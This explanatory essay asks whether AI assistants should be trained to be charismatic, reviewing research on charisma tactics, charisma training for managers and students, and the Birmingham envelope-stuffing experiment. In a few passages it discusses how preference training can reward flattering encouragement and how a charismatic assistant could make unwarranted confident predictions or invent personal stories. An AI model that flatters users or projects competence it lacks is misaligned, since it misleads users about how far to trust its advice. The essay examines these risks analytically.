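# Should AI assistants be trained to be charismatic? What research on charisma shows

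## What charisma means in research, and what it would mean in a chatbot

Charisma is influence through the values, symbols and emotion a speaker uses to deliver a message, rather than through rewards, threats or expertise. The sociologist Max Weber gave the word its modern sense to describe prophets and revolutionaries. Psychologists and economists now study charisma in managers, politicians and ordinary people, and have broken it down into techniques that people can practise and researchers can count. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude could use many of the same techniques. Whether they should is a practical question, because every assistant has some manner of speaking, and its developers largely determine it in training.

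A language model, the program underneath an assistant, is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, after which it can imitate many styles of writing. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the replies they want until its own replies resemble them. A developer who wants more metaphors can put more metaphors in the examples. In preference training, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train the assistant to give replies that rate higher. Often a second model is trained to predict people's picks and is used in their place. Preference training can change the assistant's manner without anyone intending it. If raters slightly favour replies that encourage them, the training rewards encouragement along with whatever else made those replies good.

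*Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) proposed a blueprint for machines that appear charismatic, but almost nobody has trained a language model specifically for charisma and measured the effect on users. Experiments on chatbots have mostly tested a component of charisma or a related trait, such as warmth or persuasiveness. Evidence about a friendly chatbot therefore applies to a charismatic one only to the extent that charisma is defined to include friendliness.

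### From a gift to a kind of signal

In classical Greek, *charis* could mean charm, beauty or gratitude. Weber took the term "charisma" from writing on religion and applied it to a type of authority. *Charisma*, a review by Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), traces the concept's later history. Weber's charismatic leaders had "specifically exceptional powers or qualities", rose in times of distress, and broke with bureaucratic routines, which returned as the leaders' effect wore off. His idea is very hard to study because he never made clear what the gift consisted of or how to measure it. A later sociologist, Amitai Etzioni, drew a distinction that has lasted better, between leaders' use of threats, material rewards and symbols to get their way. In his terms, charisma is symbolic power.

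Robert House published the first psychological theory of charisma in 1977. He attributed charisma to the leader's behaviour, the situation and the needs of followers. He also listed behaviours that researchers could look for, such as setting high expectations, expressing confidence that followers can meet them, and modelling the conduct the leader wants. Yet House still identified charismatic leaders by their "profound and extraordinary effects on followers", which defines charisma by the results it is supposed to cause.

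In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti defined charisma as symbolic influence with emotional and ideological foundations, and distinguished it from reward, coercion and expertise. The 2016 review by Antonakis and colleagues dropped the word "influence" and defined charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling", because influence is an outcome. A speaker can appeal to right and wrong, use memorable images and show real passion without moving anyone. The same speech may win over listeners who share the speaker's values and make others loathe the speaker. So where researchers call charisma a form of influence, it is safer to read this as an attempt at influence, and experiments are needed to test whether the attempt succeeds. The definition also doesn't consider the speaker's own morals, so demagogues and saints can both qualify.

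The definition does not fit a chatbot perfectly, because it concerns leaders and followers, and someone who asks an assistant about a tax form is not following a leader. The list of techniques applies more easily.

### Twelve tactics, and how to count them

Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti compiled twelve charismatic leadership tactics, nine of them verbal, and used them to train managers and business students. The tactics are observable techniques that make a speaker seem charismatic. The examples below come from *Learning Charisma* (2012), an article the same three researchers wrote for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*. The middle column gives what the researchers think each tactic does, and mostly follows *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021). These explanations go well beyond what anyone has shown for each tactic separately.

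| Verbal tactic | What it is supposed to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor, simile or analogy | Simplify the message and help recall | Martin Luther King Jr. said that America had given its black citizens "a bad check" |
| Story or anecdote | Call up images and point to a moral | A manager in a crisis recalls how a climbing team survived a storm on the Eiger |
| Contrast | Set what to do against what not to do | A senior manager tells a colleague to play less defence and more offence |
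| Rhetorical question | Create suspense and direct attention to the answer | An executive with impossible targets asks how anyone can change a plane's engine in mid-flight |
| Three-part list | Give an impression of completeness | The best product, the best team, and still a missed sales target |
| Moral conviction | Draw attention to what is right | A charity manager says that hungry children will pay for a logistical mess, and that this is wrong |
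| Sentiments of the group | Make listeners identify with the speaker | A director tells a beaten team, "We all feel disappointed and demotivated" |
| High goals | Make listeners feel competent and focus their effort | In 1998 the head of Sharp announced that by 2005 all the televisions it sold in Japan would be LCD models |
| Confidence that listeners can reach the goals | Make the effort seem worthwhile | An engineer tells a team that it can get a prototype to manufacturing in three months |

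The three nonverbal tactics are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. In *Signaling Charisma*, Bastardoz (2021) groups all twelve tactics into framing (the first five in the table), substance (the next four) and delivery (the three nonverbal ones). An assistant that only writes can use all nine verbal tactics but none of the delivery tactics. A spoken assistant has a voice, and an animated character on a screen could also use gestures and facial expressions. *Learning Charisma* recommends the verbal tactics for everyday conversations as well as speeches.

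Some evidence suggests that the list measures a real quality. *Learning Charisma* reports that eight of ten successive US presidential races were won by the candidate who used the verbal tactics more. Candidates gave the speeches before the vote, so the results could not have affected what they said. But ten elections is a small sample, and a campaign that can afford good speechwriters probably has other advantages.

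To score a transcript, researchers mark which of the nine verbal charismatic tactics each sentence contains, then divide the total number of tactics by the number of sentences. The result, called tactic density, can exceed 1 because one sentence can contain several tactics. Antonakis and colleagues wrote two speeches for a field experiment in Birmingham. Coders found 16 tactics in the 41 sentences of one speech (a density of 0.39) and 44 in the 48 sentences of the other (0.92).

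The measure is usable but a bit crude. Two coders working independently agreed on 97% of the yes-or-no judgements for the plainer speech and 96% for the other. Most of those judgements were an easy "no", however, and after the researchers corrected for chance, agreement fell to 0.63 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Density also counts a weak metaphor the same as a brilliant one. And because the Birmingham speeches differed in many tactics at once, comparing them can't show which tactics are effective.

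### Influence and affability

People also call friends, teachers and shopkeepers charismatic, even when they have no mission or followers. In *Charisma in Everyday Life*, Tskhay and colleagues (2018) aimed to define this ordinary use of the word. They asked just over a hundred American volunteers to name four characteristics of charismatic people, according to Jarrett (2017) in *Psychologists have developed the first scientific test of everyday charisma*. Further volunteers judged how well the suggestions fitted and rated themselves on them, and the researchers cut the list to six statements. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, they found that the six statements formed two groups.

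Influence is the power to lead others. Its three statements are about having a presence in a room, being able to influence people, and knowing how to lead a group. Affability is making others feel at ease, and its statements are about making people comfortable, smiling often, and getting along with anyone.

The two components, affability and influence, were linked to different results in the researchers' tests. In one test, pairs of students who had never met talked for ten minutes, and partners found those with higher affability scores more likable. In another, students read aloud a strong or weak version of an argument for wind energy, and strangers rated the recordings. Listeners found the weak argument more persuasive when the speaker had a high influence score. Affability made a difference only for female speakers, which the researchers attributed to an expectation that women be warm.

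This matters for chatbots because developers and researchers have mostly tried to add warmth, meaning friendly, empathetic language that signals good intentions. Warmth is close to affability, which is only part of charisma. Schuller and colleagues report from the same validation work that influence scores were related to competence but not to warmth, while affability was related to both. They also describe a popular three-part model, by the author Olivia Fox Cabane, in which Steve Jobs had presence and power but lacked warmth. An assistant that sympathises and reassures is more affable, but it may be no better at getting people to do things. Only one of the nine verbal tactics, voicing what the listeners feel, looks much like warmth. Findings about warm models therefore cover roughly half of charisma, and that half has less to do with leadership.

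### Why questionnaires mislead

For decades researchers mostly measured charisma by surveying people who worked with a leader. The most common survey, the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, grew out of the psychologist Bernard Bass's work in the 1980s and includes an item on whether the leader "displays a sense of power and confidence". Antonakis and colleagues devote much of their 2016 review to criticizing this approach.

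Part of the trouble is circularity. If charismatic leaders are defined as those who have extraordinary effects on followers, then it is true by definition that they have such effects. The reviewers compare this to measuring the effective practices of companies to predict which companies are effective. A better definition would not fix the ratings, because charisma and performance can rise together even if the leader's way of speaking did nothing. A team that does well for its own reasons can make its boss more confident. People who know that the team did well can remember the boss as more inspiring. A third factor, such as a generous training budget, can also raise both the rating and the results.

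The reviewers excluded 98 quantitative articles that treated such ratings as if they were causes, and kept 112. Among those 112, they found one field experiment with working people.

They recommend counting the tactics in recordings and texts or, better, deliberately varying the speaker's behaviour and comparing listeners' responses. A questionnaire is still useful after an experiment to check whether listeners noticed any difference. The six-item test of everyday charisma has a milder form of the same problem, since "has the ability to influence people" describes an effect. The wind-energy test partly avoids this because the speakers rated themselves and strangers judged the recordings. But nobody changed how the speakers behaved, so those with high scores may have differed from the others in many other ways.

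A company could easily repeat the mistake with a chatbot by asking users how charismatic they find it and then showing that those who give high ratings also use it most. Heavy users may simply think well of a product they are used to. But developers can run experiments more easily than leadership researchers can. They can make two versions of one model that give the same content in different manners and randomly assign users to them, without hiring an actor or rehearsing a second speech.

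### What the manner tells a listener

The 2016 review uses an idea from economics to explain why listeners respond to metaphors and moral talk. A signal is a visible act that conveys something others cannot observe directly. The standard example is a degree, from which an employer can infer a graduate's ability and motivation because people who lack these find it hard to get one. Bastardoz applies the idea to charisma in detail, arguing that framing tactics signal intelligence, since apt stories and fresh metaphors are hard for an unintelligent speaker to produce. Substance tactics signal intentions, because leaders use them to state which values they mean to act on. On this account, people evolved to heed such signals in small groups, where everyone knew the leader's record and a fraud would not have lasted long.

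The evolutionary part is hard to test, and the evidence on intelligence is mixed. The 2016 review cites research in which more intelligent people produced more creative metaphors, but Tskhay and colleagues found no relation between self-rated charisma and results on a standard reasoning test. Both findings could be right, since making a good metaphor is quite different from rating oneself as charismatic.

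Antonakis and colleagues do not assume that a leader's signals carry accurate information about competence or about the rightness of the cause. Observers draw conclusions from them anyway, and give the leader the benefit of the doubt when they are uncertain. Bastardoz thinks the signal has become easy to fake, because a speaker can copy stories from the internet and followers seldom know much about a leader's past. The advice is to look for things that are hard to fake, such as personal sacrifice (Gandhi and Mandela went to prison for their causes) or consistency over a long time.

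Bastardoz is writing about human leaders, but the argument extends fairly easily to language models. A model produces a metaphor about as easily as a plain sentence. The same model, with the same knowledge and the same errors, can answer in either style, so the style is evidence about the developers' choices but not about whether the answer is correct. If users interpret the style as they would a human speaker's, they will credit the assistant with competence and good intentions without evidence. A chatbot can't make sacrifices in any obvious sense, but it can build a track record. Over some months, a user can find out whether its rousing advice was also good advice, at least on matters the user can check.

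### The same advice in two manners

The following pair of replies is constructed for this text and did not come from any model. A student who has failed a statistics exam asks how to prepare for the retake. A plain reply might run:

> Four half-hour sessions a week would give you twelve hours of practice before the retake in six weeks. I suggest spending most of each session answering old exam questions from memory, which usually works better than rereading your notes. You could mark your answers straight away, write down the topics you got wrong, and start the next session with them. If a topic is still unclear after two attempts, you could ask your tutor to explain it.

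Here is the same advice with the verbal tactics added:

> Failing an exam you worked for is miserable, and you probably don't want to open those notes again. So what can you do with the six weeks before the retake? Treat them like training for a race: four half-hour sessions a week, twelve hours in all. Spend most of each session answering old exam questions from memory instead of rereading your notes, because that usually works better. Mark your answers straight away, write down the topics you got wrong, and start the next session with them. If a topic is still unclear after two attempts, ask your tutor to explain it. You owe it to yourself to understand this subject, not just to pass. Aim to answer every question on the last old paper without your notes. You can get there.

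The plain reply has six sentences and one tactic, the contrast between answering questions and rereading notes, so its density is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. The second has nine tactics in nine sentences, a density of 1.00. In order, its sentences contain the listener's sentiments, a rhetorical question, a simile, a contrast, a three-part list, no tactic, moral conviction together with another contrast, a high goal, and confidence. The gap is wider than in Birmingham, where even the plainer speech was fairly rhetorical. A second coder might well disagree with one or two of these codings, for instance over whether owing something to oneself is a moral matter.

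Both replies contain the same facts about the exam and the study method: six weeks, twelve hours, practice over rereading, the tutor as a last resort. The framing tactics don't change these facts, but the substance tactics add new content. "You can get there" is a prediction, and the assistant has seen none of the student's work to support it. The opening sentence is a guess about the student's feelings, and the goal of a perfect practice paper is a demand that isn't in the plain reply. Developers who wanted charisma with no change in content could use the metaphors and lists fairly safely, but they would have to decide case by case whether the confidence was warranted.

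Telling stories is one of the verbal tactics of charisma, but an assistant has no personal past to draw on. A human tutor could describe failing an exam years ago and passing on the second try. An assistant would have to borrow someone else's story or make one up.

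## Teaching managers and students to be charismatic

If charisma consists largely of observable tactics, people should be able to learn it, although Weber thought of it as a gift that few people have. Early attempts to teach it left room for doubt. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis and colleagues note that one course for practising managers had no control group and that its participants also improved at something the teachers had not tried to change. Another experiment had a control group, but only young students took part.

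Antonakis and colleagues ran two studies with older participants, one with managers at work and one with MBA students on film. They report an average effect size (d) of 0.62, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely individual scores spread. About 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.62 is respectable for a course, but it averages two quite different measurements, which should be considered separately.

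### Managers and their co-workers

The managers worked for a Swiss company with about 20,000 employees. Thirty-four volunteered. Their average age was 42, and three were women. The researchers asked each manager's subordinates, peers and bosses for ratings, and 343 people replied, about ten per manager. Then they randomly assigned half the managers to training and half to a control group, which got the same workshop after the study. Three months after the training, 321 co-workers gave a second round of ratings.

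The workshop lasted five hours. Antonakis explained the twelve tactics and showed scenes from films such as *Dead Poets Society*, and the managers wrote short speeches in pairs. One member of each pair delivered the speech and the others commented. Afterwards each manager read a report on the co-workers' first ratings, wrote a plan for becoming more charismatic at work, and discussed it privately with Antonakis for about an hour. The managers also took home a recording and transcript of King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The researchers estimate that the training took each manager at least 30 hours, including regular practice over the next twelve weeks.

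Co-workers who knew about the training might have seen improvement because they expected it. The researchers therefore told the co-workers that the second round was a check on whether leadership ratings stay stable, and asked the trained managers not to mention the workshop.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers' average charisma rating rose from 2.46 to 2.99. But the control group's rose too, from 2.49 to 2.88, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the training look almost four times as effective as it was. The researchers presume that the control managers made an effort because they knew their colleagues would rate them again. A change in the questionnaire's wording may also have raised everyone's scores. Raters were first asked how often a manager showed each quality, and later how strongly they agreed that the manager showed it, on a longer scale that the researchers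 then halved.

After adjusting for the first ratings and for factors such as age and language, the researchers estimated that the training raised ratings by 0.15 points, an effect size of 0.47. Without that adjustment, the final gap between the groups was only 0.11 points, too small to rule out chance. The first ratings predicted the second very closely, so adjusting for them removed most of the differences between managers that had nothing to do with the course. The researchers had planned for this because the company limited how many managers could take part. They had calculated that about 30 would be enough with a first round of ratings, compared with at least 100 without one. The method is sound, but with 17 managers in each group, two or three unusual people could shift the estimate a good deal.

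The ratings came from the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which Antonakis later criticised at length. Random assignment removes part of the problem, since teams that do well for their own reasons should be about equally common in both groups. But it can't show which part of the training worked, because the managers had feedback and private coaching as well as lessons in the tactics, and some may just have come back more confident. The researchers raise this last possibility themselves and designed the second study partly to address it.

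### The same speech, six weeks later

The 41 MBA students were 35 years old on average and had worked for about nine years. The researchers asked them to imagine running a division of a multinational company in serious trouble, and to prepare a four-minute speech announcing drastic measures that the staff would not like. They filmed the speeches and gave each student a copy, with comments on the tactics in it. The students then took a 20-hour course much like the managers' workshop, with more theory, role-playing and discussion. Six weeks later they were filmed giving the speech again, wearing the same clothes and announcing the same main decisions. By then they had spent 80 to 90 hours on the exercise.

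To see whether the course had worked, coders who did not know its purpose marked which of the twelve tactics each speech contained. This is a cruder measure than tactic density, since a speech with one metaphor scores the same as a speech with ten. The coders gave credit only for tactics that the speaker used well. In a classroom exercise, one student had used an uninspiring metaphor, describing the company as an eagle that had lost a wing and would carry on with the other. *Charisma involves teachable behaviours* (Fradera, 2011) warns that inexperienced speakers who overdo the techniques can slip into self-parody. The average share of tactics credited doubled from 24% to 48%, or from about three of the twelve to about six.

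This study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from giving the same speech twice. To help account for this, the researchers also measured skills that the course did not teach. Two other coders scored each speech for things like clear pronunciation, correct English, logical order and nervousness. These scores also improved, from 6.60 to 7.13 out of 8, so the students had learned something beyond the tactics. The researchers then estimated how much the use of tactics had grown beyond this general improvement. The correction reduced the standardised effect from 0.57 to 0.35, which they convert to an effect size of 0.75. The same conversion gives about 1.4 for the uncorrected effect.

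They treat 0.75 as a lower bound, because learning the tactics may have made the students better at speaking in general. That seems a little optimistic. The correction only removes learning that shows up in pronunciation, structure and the like, and someone who has six weeks to think about a speech may well find a better story for it without taking any course. Also, one coder scored all the first speeches and the other scored all the second ones, so scores could have risen simply because the second coder was more generous. The two had agreed on 85% of their judgements in a trial with six other speakers, which makes a large difference in generosity unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. A group of students who rehearsed for six weeks without the course would have resolved most of these doubts, and the researchers agree that a control group would have been cleaner.

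The figure of 0.62 is the average of 0.47 for managers and 0.75 for students, weighted by the number of participants. The abstract describes it as an effect on ratings of charisma, but only the managers' figure is based on ratings in the ordinary sense, which are opinions that colleagues formed over months. The students' figure comes from coders who checked for techniques the students had just learned. The managers' figure is therefore the better estimate of how much more charismatic training makes a person seem to others.

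### Trust, competence and influence

Looking charismatic is of limited use unless it also changes what else people think of the speaker. In both studies, raters also judged how leader-like, competent and trustworthy each person was, how easily the person could influence others, and how much they liked the person as a leader. The students were rated by 135 other students who did not know about the training. Each rater watched three or four speeches, each by a different speaker.

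The middle column below shows how many points the training itself added to the managers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 8. The right-hand column shows how strongly the ratings of the students' speeches rose with the number of tactics in them, adjusted for lasting differences between speakers, such as looks. The columns use different units, so only the order of the results within each can be compared.

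| Rating | Managers: points added by training | Students: standardised link with tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-like | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Competent | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Liked as a leader | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Able to influence others | 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.37 |
| Trusted | 0.14 (could be chance) | 0.25 |

Both groups gained most in leader-likeness and competence and least in trust. The managers' gains in trust and influence were too small to distinguish from zero. A study of 34 people can easily miss a real effect, so the training may still have increased trust. Still, the managers' training did not clearly raise influence, even though the researchers defined charisma as a form of influence.

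Antonakis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that charisma improved all five ratings in the managers' study. They base this on a second analysis, in which they first predict each manager's later charisma score and then test whether the predicted score is associated with trust, competence and the other ratings. The prediction uses the training, which the researchers assigned at random, but it depends far more on how charismatic colleagues had found the manager before the training, which was not randomly assigned. People may trust a manager they already find inspiring for other reasons, such as years of fair treatment. The direct effects in the table are smaller but safer evidence about what training does.

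The students' results have a related weakness. A second speech could differ from the first in ways that neither group of coders scored, and the raters may have responded to those differences. The comparison between speakers was also fairly artificial, since the raters saw only a few minutes of film. But they also ranked the speeches they watched from best to worst, and those with more tactics tended to rank higher, which shows that the higher ratings weren't just general politeness.

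All of these measures are impressions. Even the item on influence records an opinion that someone can influence others, without any sign that the person has done so. The researchers did not check whether the managers' teams performed better, and they call for later studies to use objective results such as financial ones. (The field experiment in Birmingham did measure people's work.)

Hausfeld (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Charismatic Signaling by Gender*, notes that the tactics have improved evaluations of leaders in a variety of settings, so the effect on opinions is not limited to these two studies. How much the tactics improve evaluations is a separate question from how well people learn them, because a course could get a speaker to use many more metaphors but only slightly change what listeners think.

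### A replication with mixed results

*Charismatic Leadership in the Age of Generative AI* (Klüser and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the training research. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists it in an online atlas of replications as having a mixed outcome. Leaders again used significantly more of the tactics after training, and charismatic signalling generally improved followers' evaluations, but linear effects did not hold for every outcome.

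An effect is linear if each additional step in charisma raises a rating by about the same amount. A study might not find a linear effect because charisma makes no difference to that rating, or because it helps up to a point and then stops helping or does harm. The word "mixed" covers both possibilities, but they have different implications for how much charisma to aim for. The evidence that people can learn charismatic behaviour is firmer, and now comes from more than one team.

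Despite the title, the recorded findings are about human leaders who took a course. They add to the evidence on teaching people to be charismatic, but they can't substitute for an experiment on charismatic chatbots.

### When more charisma is worse

The best-known evidence that charisma can go too far comes from *The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (Vergauwe and colleagues, 2018). It measured charisma as a personality trait, using leaders' own answers to a commercial questionnaire, the Hogan Development Survey. The score combines four scales, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation lists in *Charismatic Leadership* as bold, colourful, mischievous and imaginative. The researchers checked the score against subordinates' opinions of 204 business leaders, and leaders with higher scores seemed more charismatic to them, according to Hogan Assessments, which sells the questionnaire.

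The researchers then compared the charisma scores of 306 leaders with ratings of their effectiveness from superiors, peers and subordinates. Leaders with moderate charisma got the best ratings, and those with low or high charisma did worse. A further sample of 287 leaders showed the same pattern. However, Lai explains in *The Charisma of Leaders is a Double-edged Sword* that the more charismatic the leaders were, the more effective they thought they were.

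Vergauwe and colleagues explain the curve by how leaders act. Leaders with little charisma do too little strategic work, such as setting a direction and planning ahead. Very charismatic leaders do plenty of that but neglect operational work, such as organising people day to day and getting things finished. Statistically, these two kinds of behaviour accounted for the whole curve. Vergauwe told Cosmos, in *How much charisma does a leader need?*, that these behaviours mattered more than the arrogance and self-centredness that people usually blame when charismatic leaders fail. Charisma also became a drawback only at a higher level for well-adjusted leaders, roughly those who stay calm under pressure.

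The explanation is plausible, and finding the curve again in a second sample makes the curve itself more credible. But the researchers only observed leaders and didn't change how charismatic they were, so something else about very charismatic people could explain their lower ratings. Their measure also differs a lot from the tactics in the 2011 studies. Vergauwe's dissertation, *Personality and leadership* (2017), treats charisma as a set of personal characteristics, and a bold and mischievous manager may well find routine administration tedious whether or not he uses metaphors. The curve therefore doesn't show that a speech with nine tactics works worse than one with six. It also doesn't show developers how much charisma is safe for an assistant, since an assistant doesn't neglect routine work because it has become more inspiring. At most there is a loose parallel in short replies, where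 sentences about high goals take up room that practical detail could have used.

In *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, the economist Hermalin proposes another way charisma could backfire. In his theoretical analysis, greater charisma can lead leaders to put less effort into serving their followers. Unlike a poorly organised leader, such a leader could do the work but has less reason to. This argument, too, is about human leaders, who choose how hard to work.

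### Learning the manner without the judgement

The students' study comes close to separating how people speak from what they propose. The students announced the same main decisions in their second speeches as in their first, and raters gave higher marks for competence to speeches with more tactics, though no one had found that the decisions were any wiser. The students may have learned something about leadership in 20 hours of class, but the researchers did not test their knowledge or judgement, and the raters could hardly have assessed either from a short speech about an imaginary company. Charisma is therefore teachable in the sense that people can learn to behave in ways that others find charismatic, and they can do so without knowing more about their subject or making better decisions.

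Schuller and colleagues similarly argue that speakers who learn to make their voices sound charismatic come across as charismatic, although their personality has not changed. They call this an attribution error because listeners mistake a skill for a character trait.

This doesn't make the training dishonest. A manager who has a good plan but presents it dully may badly need the training, and staff may benefit from understanding what the plan is for. But the course doesn't check whether a manager's plan is good, so managers with bad plans can use the same tactics.

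Listeners may not notice the difference between new and long-standing charisma either. Some students at first felt uncomfortable with the tactics and worried about seeming inauthentic, and they felt more at ease only after the second filming. Yet when the researchers talked to the raters, none had suspected an act. The researchers report the students' discomfort only as an anecdote, and strangers watching a few short films may be the easiest audience to convince. But the managers' co-workers, who had months to form an opinion, also rated the trained managers as more charismatic.

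A language model needs even less instruction. *Harnessing Large Language Models* (2024) used ChatGPT to write around 10,000 examples of each tactic, then used them to train a program that detects charismatic language. One prompt was for 1,232 sentences setting ambitious goals for followers in the plain wording of a normal presentation, with Sharp's announcement about LCD televisions as an example. Sharp presumably considered whether it could make the televisions, but ChatGPT could write its goals without a company, followers or a plan to achieve them.

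## A charismatic speech to temporary workers in Birmingham

The training studies did not check whether anyone worked harder for a more charismatic manager, which takes more time and effort than giving a speaker a high rating. Antonakis and colleagues tested this in Birmingham in November 2013, when the city's children's hospital was preparing a Christmas appeal to raise money to help families be with sick children over the holiday. The hospital needed about 30,000 letters put in envelopes, and the researchers hired temporary workers through an employment agency to do it. The job was real, and the workers learned only afterwards that they had also taken part in a study.

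### Envelopes, speeches and a bonus

The workers came to the agency's office in groups of about eight. They spent 25 minutes learning the task and picked up two boxes with materials for up to 350 letters. Before they left, a professional actor calling himself Mike gave a five-minute speech about the importance of the job. They did the work at home and brought the envelopes back the next day.

Workers had to check each letter for printing faults, fold it, copy a code by hand onto a donation form, add a return envelope and seal everything up. They did this at home, so they could not imitate or compete with each other, but the researchers also couldn't see how long anyone worked or whether relatives helped.

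The researchers randomly assigned 15 sessions to three conditions, five to each. In the first, the actor gave a standard speech and the workers earned a fixed £28.40, the minimum wage for three hours of work plus an hour and a half of travel and instruction. In the second, the wage was the same but the actor gave a charismatic speech. In the third, the workers heard the standard speech and could earn a bonus on top of the fixed wage, at 12 pence for each envelope after the first 220. In a trial run, each envelope had cost about 13 pence in wages, so the researchers could hardly have offered a higher bonus without losing money on it.

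The two speeches had the same number of words and gave much the same information, but the charismatic one had a tactic density of 0.92, against 0.39 for the standard one. The University of Lausanne's *Experiments on Charisma* provides videos and transcripts of both. In the charismatic version, the actor calls each letter a "ticket for a child to attend Christmas" and tells a story about a girl throwing stranded starfish back into the sea. An old man tells her there are thousands of them and she can't possibly make a difference. She throws in another and says she made a difference to that one. The standard speech makes the same point by assuring workers that every letter helps.

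The researchers deliberately kept the moral appeal about equally strong, and coders found nine expressions of moral conviction in one speech and ten in the other. The biggest changes were in framing. Rhetorical questions, for example, went from none to eight, and lists from two to nine. Coders also counted about 25 fitting gestures and facial expressions in the standard speech and 150 in the charismatic one, so the experiment tested words and delivery together. The content was not perfectly matched either, since the standard speech refers to serious illness where the charismatic one mentions cancer and leukaemia. Such details might move people however the speaker presents them.

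### Forty more envelopes for the same pay

In all, 106 workers did the job.

| | Standard speech | Charismatic speech | Standard speech with piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 35 | 41 | 30 |
| Average number of envelopes | 230.9 | 271.2 | 277.7 |
| Median number of envelopes | 210 | 320 | 317 |
| Wage cost per envelope | 12.3p | 10.5p | 13.4p |
| Quality checks passed | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Average time worked, by workers' own account | 245 minutes | 263 minutes | 267 minutes |

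Workers who heard the charismatic speech completed 17% more envelopes than those who heard the standard one (p = 0.017). The p-value means that if the speeches worked equally well, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than two of a hundred such experiments. Piece-rate pay raised output by 20% (p = 0.025). The charismatic speech and piece-rate pay did about equally well (p = 0.80), though the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference between them because each group had so few workers.

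The charismatic speech reduced the wage cost per envelope by about 15%, because workers completed more envelopes for the same pay. That saved about £540 over 30,000 letters, so spending more than that on making the speech more charismatic would have lost money overall. Each envelope cost slightly more with the bonus, but that difference could be due to chance.

To see whether the faster workers had been careless, the researchers opened three envelopes from each worker and inspected the bundles, using 20 checks in all. They found no significant differences in quality. They admit this test was fairly limited, but it gives no sign that the speech increased output by lowering quality.

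The charismatic speech seems mainly to have led people who would have stopped partway to nearly finish their boxes. The median worker completed 210 envelopes after the standard speech and 320 after the charismatic one. The most productive quarter completed at least 320 after the standard speech and at least 337 after the charismatic one, but they had little room to improve because the boxes held only 350.

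The strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the analysis. Five people attended a session but did no work, and none of them had heard the charismatic speech. Counting them as having completed zero envelopes widens the gap from 40 to 58 (p = 0.007). Adjusting for age and gender narrows it to 37 (p = 0.071). Workers in the same session may also have influenced each other slightly, and allowing for this raises the p-value for the main comparison to 0.056. All these estimates favour the charismatic speech, but five sessions per condition are too few to measure the effect very precisely. The experiment also used only one actor and one pair of speeches, so part of the effect could be due to an unusually good starfish story.

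The result is quite striking as a demonstration of compliance. A stranger spoke for five minutes, and people did noticeably more of what he asked without being paid more. Even the workers who heard the standard speech said they had worked for over four hours on average, although the wage covered only three hours at home. The charismatic group reported another 18 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. But the extra work benefited children in hospital, and Antonakis and colleagues ask whether the speech would have worked if the envelopes had contained advertisements for an ordinary product, but their experiment didn't test that.

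### Pay, inner reward and effort

In standard economic theory, the style of a message makes no difference, because only its information matters. To allow for style, the researchers added charisma to a simple model of how much work a person chooses to do:

U = m(a) + n(a, c) − k(a)

Here *a* is the number of envelopes and *U* is how well off the worker is overall. Pay is *m*, and *k* is the burden of the effort, including boredom and lost time. The inner reward from doing the work is *n*, which depends on both *a* and *c*, how charismatic the speaker seems.

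The crucial assumption is that charisma raises the inner satisfaction a worker gets from each further envelope. A good mood alone would not be enough, because workers could enjoy it without working. In an invented example, a worker who has finished 230 envelopes would get nine units of satisfaction and ten units of tedium from the next one, and so stops. If a better speech raises the satisfaction from that envelope to twelve units, the worker carries on until the tedium grows to match. A bonus has the same effect on output, but it offsets the tedium with pay instead of raising the satisfaction from the work itself.

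The inner reward can also be relief from guilt. The researchers point out that the model makes the same predictions whether people enjoy helping or feel bad about not helping. The difference could matter a lot to the workers, since one might finish the evening pleased and another only less ashamed. A developer who counted only the tasks users completed after a rousing message could not tell these cases apart.

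The researchers call the model ad hoc, and it describes how a speech could increase effort but not why charisma would do so. One of their own checks raises a doubt about it. They recruited 301 British people online to watch one of the speeches on video and rate it. The charismatic version scored higher for charisma, at 5.42 against 4.58 on a scale from 1 to 7, but it did not make the task seem more meaningful to the raters or leave them feeling different emotions.

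This is hard to explain if the inner reward is a sense of doing something worthwhile. But the raters didn't stuff envelopes themselves, so they may not have felt what the workers felt. Or the speech may have worked in another way, such as by making workers reluctant to disappoint the speaker. The experiment shows that output rose, but the reason is still fairly uncertain.

### A game of sharing or keeping

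Antonakis and colleagues used a standard economic game, the public goods game, in the laboratory to look for the conditions under which charisma works. Four players each receive 20 points per round and divide them between a private account and a common pool. A point in the private account is worth one point to its owner, while a point in the pool gives 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor.

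Each player ends the round with 20 points if all four keep everything, and with 32 if all four contribute everything. But if one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. So the group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping everything, whatever the others do. The same four people played ten rounds for real money, and contributions tended to fall as the game went on.

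Before the first round, most of the players watched a video in which an actor explained the dilemma and urged everyone to contribute. Again there was a standard version and a charismatic one. The players were students in Lausanne, with a different group for each of the three experiments. In the first, they watched the video alone at their computers. The second was similar, except that each point in the pool also produced a small donation to a children's hospital, which made the choice more like the one in Birmingham. In the third, the students watched the video together on a large television. They had to stay silent, and then returned to their computers to play the game with the hospital donation.

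| Experiment | Students | Average contribution, standard speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching alone | 436 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| Watching alone, with hospital donation | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 0.77 |
| Watching together, with hospital donation | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 0.03 |

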